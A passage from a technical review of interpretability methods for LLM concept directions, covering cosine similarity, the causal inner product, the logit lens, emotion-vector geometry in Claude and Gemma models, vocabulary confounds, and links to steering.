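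A more basic objection is that training may not determine the scale of each dimension. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for a simple recommender system that represents users and items as vectors and predicts a user's interest in an item from their dot product. Stretching a dimension in the user vectors and shrinking it by the same factor in the item vectors changes the cosines but not the predictions. For one permissible choice of scale, every item has a cosine of zero with every other item. The result holds for one common training method. Another method, which penalises large user vectors and large item vectors separately, gives unique cosines, though nobody has shown that they are the best measure of similarity. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, but did not test any.

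*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) points out that a language model's final hidden states can be rescaled without changing the logits, as long as the unembedding matrix W_U is rescaled to compensate. This can change the cosine between two directions. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first dimension by 3, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. If we also divide the first column of W_U by 3, every logit stays the same.

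This argument is limited because Park and colleagues apply it to the vector that W_U multiplies, which has already gone through the final normalisation. Stretching the residual stream would change σ, the scale that the normalisation divides by, and therefore change the output. Rotating the stream would not change σ, but rotations don't change cosines either. The ordinary cosine is therefore less arbitrary for residual-stream directions than for recommender vectors. It also works better than the argument might suggest. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that unrelated concepts tend to be nearly at right angles in Llama 2 under the ordinary dot product, although the training objective doesn't require it.

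### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose choosing the scale by a principle. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, such as language and gender in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Separable concepts should then be at right angles. Assuming that a random word's value on one such concept says nothing about its value on the other, they derive a replacement for the dot product, the causal inner product:

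⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

Here a and b are differences between rows of W_U, such as "queen" minus "king", and Cov(γ) is the covariance of all the rows over the vocabulary. Multiplying by the inverse of Cov(γ), called whitening, evens out the scales of different directions. The principle leaves one number per dimension free in the formula, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 for simplicity.

In Llama 2 7B, most of their 27 concepts were nearly at right angles under this measure. The exceptions mostly made sense, since verb forms were related to other verb forms and languages to other languages. Later work has weakened this evidence. Lee and colleagues cite findings that random concepts are also nearly at right angles in high dimensions, and that whitening can produce the same result for random vectors. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality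 appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats values near zero under this measure as a sign that two concepts are separable, but that conclusion needs a comparison with random directions.

Acharya and colleagues tested whether whitening helps transfer concept directions from one language to another. Whitening beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons, and a version with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors did so in 51.0%. These results give no sign that the particular axes of the covariance carry meaning, though they don't directly test cosines between concepts.

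Applying the formula to a concept direction from the residual stream would also be a mistake, because it is meant for differences between rows of W_U. The two kinds of vector have to change in opposite ways for the logits to stay the same, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also sets out. For two residual-stream directions v₁ and v₂, the inverse therefore disappears:

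⟨v₁, v₂⟩ = v₁ᵀ Cov(γ) v₂

Strictly, this applies only at the output, after the gain. Park and colleagues did not study middle layers, and Lee and colleagues stress that the guarantees do not extend to them. *How to track your tangent space* includes preliminary work with two other measures, one based on the covariance and the other, the Fisher metric, based on how much a change in the vector alters the output probabilities. Until one measure proves better, it is sensible to check whether a conclusion holds under more than one.

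### Why the two checks overlap

Token scores are dot products with the rows of W_U, so v₁ᵀ Cov(γ) v₂ is the covariance of the two directions' token scores over the vocabulary. Dividing it by the standard deviations of those scores gives their correlation. The cosine between two residual-stream directions under the causal inner product is therefore the correlation between their logit-lens scores.

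The ordinary cosine is closely related. If s₁ = W_U v₁ and s₂ = W_U v₂ are the two lists of scores (with the gain merged into W_U if the researcher applies it), then

s₁ · s₂ = v₁ᵀ (W_Uᵀ W_U) v₂

If W_Uᵀ W_U were a multiple of the identity matrix, the cosine between the score lists would equal the cosine between the directions. The logit lens would then add no information beyond the cosine about how two concepts are related. The same reasoning applies to the J-lens, with W_U J in place of W_U.

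Hong, for example, found negative dot products between the token scores of opposite emotions. Negative cosines for the same pairs would not be independent confirmation, since both numbers come from the same two vectors and differ only in the matrix between those vectors.

In real models W_Uᵀ W_U is far from a multiple of the identity, so the cosine between two directions can differ from the cosine between their score lists. For example, if it multiplies one dimension by 100 and another by 1, the directions (0.3, 0.95) and (−0.3, 0.95) have a cosine of 0.82, but their score lists have a cosine of −0.82, because the small first entries dominate the scores. So two directions can be close and still promote opposite words. This matters in practice because Acharya and colleagues found concept directions disproportionately in the dimensions that W_U amplifies least.

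Rotating all 171 emotion vectors together would leave every cosine between them unchanged but scramble every word list. A sensible pattern of cosines therefore cannot show which direction is "happy", or that any of them relates to emotion, while a word list containing "excited" and "excitement" gives some indication. To measure how much the two checks overlap on the relations between concepts, a researcher can compute the correlation between the score lists for each pair of vectors and compare it with the pair's cosine. The more closely the two agree, the less the second check adds to the first.

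## Clusters and opposites found among concept directions

Sofroniew and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of every pair of 171 emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the results are much as most people would expect. Fear is close to anxiety, joy to excitement and sadness to grief, while emotions of opposite valence, such as joy and sadness, have negative cosines.

### The emotion map in Claude Sonnet 4.5

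Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the vectors into ten groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts each vector in the group whose average is nearest. One group contained joy, excitement and elation, another sadness, grief and melancholy, and a third anger, hostility and frustration. The evidence is in which emotions were grouped together, and the number of groups means little because the user of k-means chooses it.

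They also computed the principal components of the 171 vectors. The first accounts for 26% of their variance and the second for 15%, though the axis labels in the paper's figures give 27% and 14%. To interpret the components, they used the psychologists Russell and Mehrabian's 1977 ratings of emotion words, which cover 45 of the 171 emotions. Positions on the first component correlate with human ratings of valence at r = 0.81. Positions on the second correlate at r = 0.66 with ratings of arousal, which is how intense or energetic an emotion is.

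Principal components are at right angles by construction, so their orthogonality doesn't show that a model represents valence and arousal independently. In *Emotion Geometry in LLMs*, Camporese measured the two directions separately in Qwen3-8B, as differences in means over 120 prompts, and found a cosine of −0.079. The near-zero cosine is better evidence of independence, though it comes from a small set of prompts.

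The pattern of similarities among concept directions is also fairly stable across layers. Sofroniew and colleagues computed the cosine between every pair of directions at each of 14 layers and compared the resulting tables, which were similar from the early-middle layers onward. This comparison works even though coordinates change between layers, and it can also be used to compare models.

Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this particularly surprising. They call it a sanity check, and expect that a simple embedding model applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone, might show similar structure. They seem to have been largely right. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that vectors built from the input embeddings, before any layer has run, give a table with a similarity of 0.88 to the one from layer 31, so a similarity of 0.9 between two layers is unremarkable.

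### Replications in open models

Hollowell's Gemma vectors are arranged similarly to Claude's. The cosine similarity is 0.987 between "afraid" and "scared" and 0.977 between "joyful" and "happy". The first component explains 26.7% of the variance and has a correlation of 0.72 with human valence ratings. Resampling the 45 rated emotions gives a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.85 for this correlation, so the difference from Claude's 0.81 could easily be due to which emotions Russell and Mehrabian included.

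The clusters vary somewhat because k-means starts from random points. Hollowell ran it 50 times on the same Gemma vectors and measured agreement between groupings on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means chance. The runs agreed with one another at 0.69 on average, and with Claude's published clusters almost as well, at 0.66. Joy, anger and fear keep recognisable groups across runs, while the borders between the other groups move.

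The arousal axis is less reliable than the valence axis. At layer 31 its correlation with human ratings is 0.67, nearly the same as in Claude. But the correlation changes sign more than once in earlier layers, and at layer 31 arousal no longer falls on the second component if the components are computed from only the 45 rated emotions. Hollowell therefore doesn't count arousal as replicated. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) then repeated the analysis on six Gemma 2 models of three sizes. The valence correlation stayed between 0.71 and 0.78, but the arousal correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.67. In the smallest base model, the arousal correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.66 from one layer to the next.

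*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* tests two models from different developers, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Their first components correlate with human valence ratings at 0.76 and 0.83, respectively. These are the best values over all layers, and the ratings differ from those used for Claude, so the 0.83 does not show that Gemma-4's concept directions are more neatly arranged than Claude's.

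The valence axis appears at different depths in the two models. In Apertus, the correlation is near zero for the first half of the network, then climbs above 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4, the correlation peaks before the middle. With one of the two sets of stories, it then falls almost to zero by layer 18 of 42 and later recovers only to about 0.2. Someone who used those stories and measured Gemma-4 at two-thirds depth, the depth used for Claude, would probably have reported a failed replication.

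Yet the overall arrangement of Gemma-4's vectors changed only gradually through these layers. Something other than valence probably became the largest source of variation. The first component captures the largest source of variation, so its correlation with valence can be low even if the vectors still contain information about valence.

The arousal correlations depended on which model wrote the stories. With stories by Apertus, the best correlations were 0.17 in Apertus and 0.21 in Gemma-4. With stories by Gemma-4, they were 0.45 and 0.41. Because both models had higher correlations with Gemma-4's stories, the difference probably comes from the stories rather than the models being studied.

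Some higher correlations are weaker evidence than they look. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports a median valence correlation of 0.90 over 21 combinations of model and data source, but each correlation uses only six emotions. Six pairs of unrelated numbers have a correlation of at least 0.81, positive or negative, about one time in 20.

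Most of these vectors come from machine-written stories. In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) also extracted directions for basic emotions from tweets, dialogues and descriptions of events. In the middle and later layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, these directions were similar to those extracted from machine-written text for the same emotions, especially happiness and anger. In Gemma's early layers, some pairs of vectors for the same emotion pointed in opposite directions.

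### Families among 1,036 concepts

The 1,036 directions from Scherbakov and colleagues cover concepts closer to AI safety, such as honesty and avoiding oversight. Besides "empathy vs indifference", the directions nearest to "warmth vs coldness" in Qwen3-8B include "emotional availability vs withdrawal" (0.887) and "care vs harm" (0.850). The cosines then fall gradually, with no gap to mark where a cluster ends, so any division into clusters depends partly on the settings. Scherbakov and colleagues report 25 communities when the graph links each concept to at most 15 neighbours, and 30 communities when the limit is 30 neighbours.

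They describe 15 of these families. The table shows the average cosine between members for four of them:

| Family | Members | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and compromise | 29 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Honesty and owning up | 42 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Hiding and deflecting | 45 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Creativity and imagination | 63 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

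Across the 15 families, the average cosine similarity within a family ranges from 0.38 to 0.76 in Qwen, compared with about 0.07 for random sets of the same size. This comparison overstates the evidence for the families, because the algorithm grouped directions by similarity and would find groups with above-average cosines even among meaningless directions. The Llama and Gemma columns are better evidence, since the algorithm formed the families from Qwen's vectors alone.

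The map includes each direction and its negative, so the "hiding and deflecting" cluster can contain one side of many different pairs, such as "corporate secrecy" and "denial".

Much of the similarity comes from one shared axis, which Scherbakov and colleagues call valence. It accounts for 23.8% of the directions' squared length in Qwen, 24.6% in Gemma and 22.8% in Llama. In Llama, "earning trust vs breaking trust" has a cosine of 0.90 with this axis, "collaboration vs sabotage" has 0.87, and "exploitation vs mutual respect" has −0.80. These examples are at least as much about treating people well as about pleasantness.

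Scherbakov and colleagues used other text to check whether "valence" was a good name for the shared axis. They subtracted the average activation on one-star Amazon reviews from the average on five-star reviews. The resulting direction had a cosine of about 0.3 with the mean of the concept directions, which closely follows the shared axis. If the axis carries 23.8% of the squared length, the root-mean-square cosine between a concept direction and the axis is √0.238, or 0.49, so the review direction is probably less aligned with the axis than a typical concept is. Reviews are very different from stories, which would lower the cosine, but "valence" is still only a rough name.

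The three models agree closely about which concepts are similar. For each concept, Scherbakov and colleagues ranked the other 1,035 by cosine similarity and compared the rankings between models. The median rank correlation was 0.987. Correlations were lowest for procedural concepts, such as "exact closed-form solution" (0.868), while "active listening" exceeded 0.994. They conclude that one of these models can stand in for the others in broad questions about neighbours and clusters.

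This is reasonable for broad questions, but all three models processed the same stories. The median concept also has about two thirds of its squared length in six shared modes, so similarity in those six could account for most of the correlation. Repeating the comparison without them would show how closely the models match on finer distinctions, such as the one between "warmth" and "empathy".

### What opposites should look like

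Opposites have a lot in common, so the sign of the cosine between their directions doesn't by itself show success or failure. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". Because "hot" and "cold" appear in the same contexts, models that learn from contexts tend to give them similar vectors. Counter-fitting, one remedy for older word embeddings, pushes antonyms apart after training, but it needs a list of antonyms.

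Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested this in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 word pairs for each of several relations. Beyond the embedding layer, the cosines were nearly all close to 1 and barely distinguished synonyms from antonyms. A linear classifier trained on the activations did much better, recognising 98% of antonym pairs and 74% of synonym pairs at its best layer in Llama.

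The experiment computed cosines between whole activations with nothing subtracted, so they were probably all so high because the activations share a large component. The classifier may also have relied on shortcuts, since dictionaries of antonyms contain many pairs like "able" and "unable" that it could recognise by the prefix. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that antonymy depends more than other relations on which two words are involved. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can hold information about opposition that cosines between activations don't reveal.

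The same thing can happen with concept directions. Suppose a researcher extracts "honest" and "deceptive" separately, each against neutral text. Stories of both kinds involve secrets, questions and the temptation to lie, so both directions contain a topic part t. They differ in a polarity part p, at right angles to t:

honest = t + p

deceptive = t − p

cosine = (‖t‖² − ‖p‖²) / (‖t‖² + ‖p‖²)

If the topic part is twice as long as the polarity part, the cosine is 0.6. Both labels are still correct, and the model still distinguishes honesty from deception. Subtracting one direction from the other removes the topic part, t, and leaves twice the polarity part, 2p. A high cosine between opposites is therefore a reason to contrast them directly, as Scherbakov and colleagues do, before concluding that the extraction has failed.

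Negative cosines have the reverse problem, because valence alone can produce them. In Gemma 2 27B the first two components carry 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance. Take two emotion vectors of equal length, each with exactly these shares of its squared length on the two components, and suppose that they have nothing else in common. Their cosine then depends only on whether they are on the same side of each axis:

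| Example | Valence | Arousal | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited and cheerful | same | same | 0.40 |
| Excited and hopeful | same | opposite | 0.13 |
| Excited and nervous | opposite | same | −0.13 |
| Excited and depressed | opposite | opposite | −0.40 |

The examples follow Hollowell's placement of these emotions, but the cosines are calculated from the assumptions, not measured. They show that two emotions can have a cosine of −0.40 even if the model represents nothing specific about their opposition. "Excited" would have the same cosine with any other unpleasant, low-energy emotion. Two emotions that are opposite only in arousal, such as "excited" and "calm", would have a slightly positive cosine, although many people would call that pair opposites.

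A better test therefore keeps valence and arousal fixed, for example by comparing the cosine between "calm" and "panicked" with the cosines between "calm" and other unpleasant, high-energy emotions, such as "outraged". If the model represents calm and panic as specific opposites, the first cosine should be lower. The result could still be ambiguous, because calm and panic are both common responses to danger, and this shared topic raises their cosine. This is a good reason to write down the expected result for each pair before computing it.

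A cosine of −1 between "happy" and "sad" would also be undesirable, because one score would always be the negative of the other and no text could score high on both. A farewell party is both happy and sad, and a model can represent that with two directions whose cosine is only moderately negative.

### What a match with people or other models shows

When Hollowell shuffled the human ratings among the 45 emotions 5,000 times, no shuffle matched the observed correlation for either axis, so the vectors must contain real information about emotion. But the correlation is weak evidence that any individual label is correct. "Guilty" and "lonely" are both unpleasant, so swapping their labels would hardly change the valence correlation.

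The match may also come from patterns in the text rather than from how a model uses its directions. Studies in the 1950s found that valence was a leading dimension of word meaning, and Hollowell notes that it is among the main components of simple word embeddings, though arousal is not. People write about pleasant things in similar ways, so models trained on similar text and tested on the same stories will tend to reproduce the pattern. In one of Hollowell's tests, even plain word counts matched emotions between two separate sets of stories 88% of the time.

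The geometry of the directions isn't enough to determine how a model uses them. Someone could alter everything in Gemma after layer 31, including the output matrix, so that the space containing the emotion vectors had no effect on it. Every cosine at layer 31 would stay the same, as would the correlation with human ratings and the agreement with other models. But adding the "desperate" vector at that layer would no longer change what the model writes.

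Testing the vectors on new text is a limited check if the test still depends on their geometry. Hollowell measured how strongly each emotion vector was active at 831,703 tokens of text from outside the story set. Pairs of vectors with high cosines tended to be active at the same tokens, and across all pairs the correlation between cosine and shared activity was 0.907. Part of this agreement follows from algebra, as it did for token scores. If the model's activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between any two vectors' activity would equal their cosine, even for random vectors. Real activations vary unevenly, so 0.907 was not guaranteed, but a fair baseline would be the same calculation for directions with shuffled labels.

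Camporese's study contains a possible case of concepts separating clearly at a layer where adding a concept direction has little influence on the output. In Qwen3-8B, the prompts separated cleanly into the four combinations of valence and arousal by layer 20 of 36. Adding the positive valence direction at that layer had almost no effect on the sentiment of the model's text, although it worked well at layers 12 to 16. The comparison used only four prompts. It also added a vector of the same length at every layer, and the residual stream usually gets longer with depth, so the later additions were probably weaker relative to the residual stream.

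## Concept or vocabulary of the training texts

The "desperate" direction in Claude promotes "bankrupt", among other words. That word fits desperation, but it could also appear just because the stories about desperate characters mention money more often than the other stories do. Both the logit lens and cosine similarity have this problem. A direction from texts about grief might promote grief words and have a high cosine with the direction for sadness just because the two sets of texts use similar vocabulary.

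Part of every difference in means comes from vocabulary alone. The residual stream is a running sum, so Scherbakov and colleagues can split a direction into the contributions that went into it:

v = Δe + (differences in what the attention and feedforward components add)

Δe is the difference between the two sets of texts in their average input embeddings. A token has the same input embedding wherever it occurs, so Δe depends only on how often each token appears:

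Δe = Σ (share of token w in texts with the concept − share in texts without it) · e_w

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and e_w is the embedding of w. Later layers can cancel this part or build on it, so we have to measure how much vocabulary matters in the middle of a model.

### How well word counts separate the stories

Scherbakov and colleagues gave the two stories in each matched pair the same premise, characters and genre, but the vocabulary still differs. Among the English stories for "admitting error vs hiding error", "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 where somebody admits an error and in none of the 200 where somebody hides one.

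To measure how well such differences reveal which side a story belongs to, they computed a difference in means without a language model. They represented each English story by counts of its words and two-word phrases, giving less weight to those that occur in many stories (TF-IDF). They subtracted the average counts for one side from the average for the other, and scored unseen stories by how far their counts lay along the resulting direction.

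The median AUROC over all 1,036 concepts was 0.986, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing 107 function words, such as "the" and "to", only lowered the median to 0.984. With shuffled labels, the AUROC was about 0.5 in the tested pairs.

Directions from the models' activations hardly did better, with medians of 0.985 to 0.997 with 128 stories per side, although that test included all five languages and the other did not. Success at sorting unseen stories from the same collection is therefore poor evidence that a direction has captured anything beyond vocabulary.

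Word counts do worst on distinctions of value or intent, with an AUROC of 0.719 for "egoism vs altruism" and 0.834 for "truthfulness vs lying", since a liar and an honest person can say the same sentence. These directions also need unusually many stories to become stable. Across all concepts, directions stabilized more slowly when the two sides used more similar words (a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.65, depending on the model). Differences in vocabulary may therefore explain much of the other directions' stability. But stories with similar words may also differ less in general, which would make the signal weaker relative to the noise.

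Other datasets show a similar range. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), counting words scored 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety training), which often involve distinctive words. Counting words works badly on phrases like "not bad", and for sentiment it scored only 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method that used a model's activations.

People mostly express concepts through characteristic words, so a model with a good representation of apology would also respond differently to the two sets of stories. This evidence therefore doesn't prove that concept directions store vocabulary. A better test is to change the words and see whether the direction changes.

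### Masking the most distinctive words

Scherbakov and colleagues did this for ten concepts in Qwen3-8B. For each concept, they found the 30 words most typical of each side and replaced every occurrence with a random filler such as "thing", "place" or "matter". They then extracted the direction again and compared it with the original. As a control, they replaced 60 other words instead. Half of the results at layer 21 were:

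| Concept | AUROC of word counts | Cosine after masking distinctive words | Cosine after masking other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Self-preservation | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Legalism | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Universalism | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Utilitarian push | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Eight of the ten directions had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.98 with their originals. At 0.96, about 8% of the new vector's squared length lies off the old direction. For "utilitarian push", the cosine was 0.78, which puts 39% of the squared length off the old direction, so a few dozen words had a large influence. This larger change was not predictable from the word-count AUROC, which was higher for several directions that barely changed.

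The experiment shows that most of these directions don't depend on a handful of words. They could still depend on the wider vocabulary of the stories, because masking leaves synonyms, less distinctive words and the topic in place. Masking also replaces only exact matches, so masking "apologize" leaves "apologized" unless that word is on the list too.

A direction made entirely of vocabulary could pass the masking test. If 1,000 words contributed equally to it, at right angles to one another, masking 60 of them would remove 6% of its squared length and leave a cosine of 0.97. The words actually masked were the most distinctive ones and probably contributed more than average, but the cosine of 0.96 still needs a comparison. One could mask the same words and recompute Δe, which contains only vocabulary. If its cosine falls much further than that of the full direction, the full direction contains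 something besides vocabulary. Running the word counter on the masked stories would also show how well it still separates them.

### Responses to individual words

A direction that only detected particular words should be most active on those words. In Qwen3-8B this is roughly true near the input but not in later layers. Scherbakov and colleagues measured how strongly each word in the stories is associated with one side of a concept, and compared this with the direction's activity at that word. The correlation fell from 0.36 near the first layer to 0.075 at the output. At layer 22 of 36, activity had a correlation of 0.44 with the preceding words. By then the direction mostly reflects the preceding passage, but this could be either the passage's meaning or a running tally of words associated with the concept.

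The emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B also respond to more than their own names. Hollowell took the 20 documents that activated each vector most, 3,420 in all. Only 148 contained the emotion word, and that word was the token with the highest activity in just 9 of them.

However, when stories are written without emotion words, the vectors can pick up the words used instead, such as those for bodily sensations. Hollowell found that 16 vectors for kinds of fear shared many top passages, and describes the group as behaving like "a single racing-heart detector". Racing hearts are common in any writing about fear, so the stories may not be the cause, but we would also expect this result if the vectors had picked up the stories' substitute for the word "afraid".

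### Words from languages outside the stories

Scherbakov and colleagues used stories in English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German, but 376 of the 1,036 directions in Qwen3-8B promote a token in a script that appears in none of the stories. For 144 of these directions, they found tokens in such scripts that fit the concept. For example, the "cooperation" direction promotes the Korean for "together" and the Japanese for "mutually", and the "uses first-person" direction promotes the Korean for "I".

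The figure of 376 means little unless we know how many random directions would also promote a token in Korean, Japanese or Arabic script. The 144 are better evidence, but someone who already knows the label has to judge whether the tokens fit it. For example, "familial duty" promotes the Korean and Japanese words for "together with", which would fit "cooperation" at least as well.

These tokens rule out the possibility that a direction contains only the literal words of its stories. But multilingual models often represent a word and its translations similarly. If the cooperation stories use "together" a lot, the direction may contain the meaning of "together" and therefore promote its Korean translation, without representing cooperation itself.

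A test on held-out languages covers all the concepts and needs no judgement about word lists. Scherbakov and colleagues extracted each direction from four languages and used it to sort stories in the fifth. The median AUROC was 0.997 to 0.999, and the direction had a median cosine of about 0.95 with one extracted from the fifth language alone. A word counter trained on the other four languages would find few of its words in Mandarin stories. The result rules out a direction tied to the spelling of particular words, though the direction could still be made of translated word meanings.

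### Emotion data without emotion words

Some researchers try to remove the confound when they write the texts. For *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and banned explicit emotion words from all 480 texts. They had Llama 3.2 3B reply to every text in six emotional styles, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each input, and subtracted the six-style average from each recording. Since all six inputs contain the same scenario, the subtraction removes its vocabulary and topic.

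The public summary of *Do LLMs “Feel”?* concludes that any remaining differences "can only be attributed to the emotion mechanism itself". This is too strong, because a system message such as "Always reply in anger" tells the model which emotion to express. The emotion word is still in the input, and it is the only difference between the six versions. After the first layer, a linear classifier could already tell the six emotions apart perfectly. This would be expected if the vectors initially recorded which word the instruction contained, since attention can carry that information to the last token within one layer. Extracting the directions with "anger" and testing them on instructions that say "fury", or that describe a situation without naming any emotion, would help show whether the directions represent the emotion or the word.

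Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tests models on texts that convey an emotion without naming it. One of the 96 short scenes describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, a photo and a small urn. Each of eight emotions appears in three topics (grief follows a death, a ruined career or a break-up), so the topic alone can't identify the emotion. In six models from the Llama and Gemma families, classifiers trained on the activations separated emotional scenes from neutral ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Performance at identifying which of the eight emotions a scene conveyed was 1 to 7% worse than on texts with emotion words, and the drop was largest in the smallest models.

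Emotion words help models to tell emotions apart, but most of the information survives without them. Keeman concludes that the results falsify the idea that models rely only on keywords. This holds for explicit emotion words, but Keeman checked the scenes against fixed lists of 20 to 25 words per emotion, which would miss "urn". A word counter trained on the scenes, like the one Scherbakov and colleagues used, would be a stricter baseline. According to *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), which offers a larger set of such scenes, the classifiers reached their perfect score between 9 and 38% of the way through the models' layers. A signal that appears this early could come from fairly simple cues.

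### Prompts that change only a number

Sofroniew and colleagues keep nearly all the words fixed. In one prompt, a user who has just taken Tylenol (a brand of paracetamol) says they feel great and have no more pain, and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg, so the two versions differ by only one digit. A method that only counted words would classify both messages as cheerful.

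In Claude's early layers, the emotion vectors showed no clear difference at that digit. The "terrified" vector responded more strongly to the dangerous dose only in later layers, with the largest difference just before the model's reply. This response requires the model to combine the number with the drug and represent the dose as dangerous.

Two related tests also show that the vectors' activity in later layers depends on more than the current word. When a user reports "not feeling" an emotion, that emotion's vector responds to the emotion word in early layers much as it does without the "not", but its activity is near zero by the late layers. When a text mentions a calm friend and later calls her only "her", the "calm" vector becomes active again at "her" in the later layers.

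A vector can pass these tests even if it mostly tracks vocabulary. Suppose the vector is the sum of a part c that tracks the situation and a part l that tracks vocabulary. Changing the dose hardly affects the response of l, so the difference between the two prompts comes almost entirely from c. That difference would appear even if l made up 90% of the vector's squared length. The logit lens and cosine similarity use the whole vector, so in that case their results would mostly reflect l.

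One way to reduce l would be to extract a direction from many pairs of prompts that differ only in a number, and measure its cosine similarity with the direction from stories. The pairs would need to cover many situations, or the new direction might represent "large number" or "overdose" instead of "terrified".

### The same analysis without running the model

The most direct baseline for clusters and opposites is to repeat the whole analysis on word counts or on simple embeddings of the same texts. Sofroniew and colleagues did not report trying this, but Hollowell did, using Gemma 2 27B's input embeddings. He averaged the embeddings of the tokens in each story from the 50th onward, then subtracted the overall mean and removed the neutral components as usual. No layer of the model ran, and word order had no effect. The results were:

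| Measure | Input embeddings only | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of first component with human valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of second component with human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Cosine of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |

The clusters from the embeddings and those from layer 31 had an agreement score of 0.48, where 1 means identical. The two least similar clustering runs at layer 31 had about the same agreement with each other (0.47).

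Sensible neighbours and recognisable families are therefore weak evidence that a direction captures more than the words of its stories. The valence axis is already present in the baseline embeddings, though it is stronger at layer 31. Only the arousal axis is nearly absent from the baseline. Even the arousal correlation may partly reflect wording, since *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* suggests that the stories with higher arousal correlations may have used language that distinguished arousal better.

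The baseline gave similar results in all six Gemma 2 models that Hollowell studied later, with valence correlations of 0.48 to 0.51 and arousal correlations of 0.13 to 0.18. In the four smaller models, the valence correlation was only 0.03 to 0.07 before he removed the neutral components. Removing these components from the layer vectors but not from the baseline would have greatly overstated what the layers add.

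Different models' emotion vectors also agree before the first layer. Hollowell fitted a map from one model's emotion vectors to another's, using four fifths of the emotions, and tested it on the rest. When the vectors were made only from input embeddings, the map placed every held-out emotion nearest its counterpart in the other model, for every pair of models. All six models come from one family and processed the same stories, so shared vocabulary could explain much of this agreement.

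Plain word counts also do well, matching 88% of the emotions between Hollowell's two sets of stories even though the sets covered different topics. Removing the emotion names from the counts made no difference, so the match comes from the rest of the stories' vocabulary.

Input embeddings do carry meaning, though, because training places related words near each other. A match with this baseline therefore shows that averaging word meanings is enough to produce the pattern, without any processing of the sentences, but it doesn't show that the direction merely reflects which words appear, regardless of their meaning.

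A researcher could apply the same baseline to the logit lens by projecting Δe through W_U and checking whether "bankrupt" still appears for "desperate". Hollowell reports that in the Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the median emotion word already ranked in the top few thousand of 256,000 tokens after the first layer, even though the story prompt bans that word. In the 27-billion-parameter models, it started near chance and did not enter the top 10,000 until halfway through the layers. So in the smaller models, some of the tendency to promote the right word is present before most of the network has run. A rank in the thousands is still far from the top five, and comparing the top-five lists from Δe and the concept direction would show how much the later layers add.

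## Whether the two checks predict detection and steering

Computing a word list takes seconds, whereas a steering experiment can require thousands of model responses. The two checks would be very useful if they predicted which directions detect a concept well and which ones change behaviour. A few studies have compared check results with test results on the same directions, and whether the checks are predictive depends heavily on what the steering is meant to achieve.

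### Emotion vectors and Claude's preferences

The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly have sensible word lists, and they also affect the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and calculated an Elo rating for each activity. Being trusted with something important was rated 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities tended to have higher ratings when the "blissful" vector was more active as the model read about them (a correlation of 0.71), and lower ratings when the "hostile" vector was more active (−0.74).

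The steering test added each of 35 vectors to the tokens of half the activities, scaled to half the average length of the residual stream. The effects included +212 points for "blissful" and −303 for "hostile". Across all the vectors, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the vector's original correlation with the ratings.

A vector's response to text predicted its steering effect well, but this comparison doesn't involve word lists, and the 12 published lists include neither "blissful" nor "hostile". The researchers also picked the 35 vectors to cover a wide range of positive and negative correlations, which tends to make the result look stronger. Valence alone could explain most of the result, because a vector that represented only pleasantness would raise ratings too. The experiment therefore can't show that "blissful" is a better label than "cheerful".

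In one example of this problem, Scherbakov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards "calm" and away from "fear", then asked it whether the future would be better or worse than today. The model replied that it was "excited to share" that the future would be a "collaborative and innovative journey". The reply is not fearful, but it is cheerful rather than calm.

### Forecasting steering from word scores

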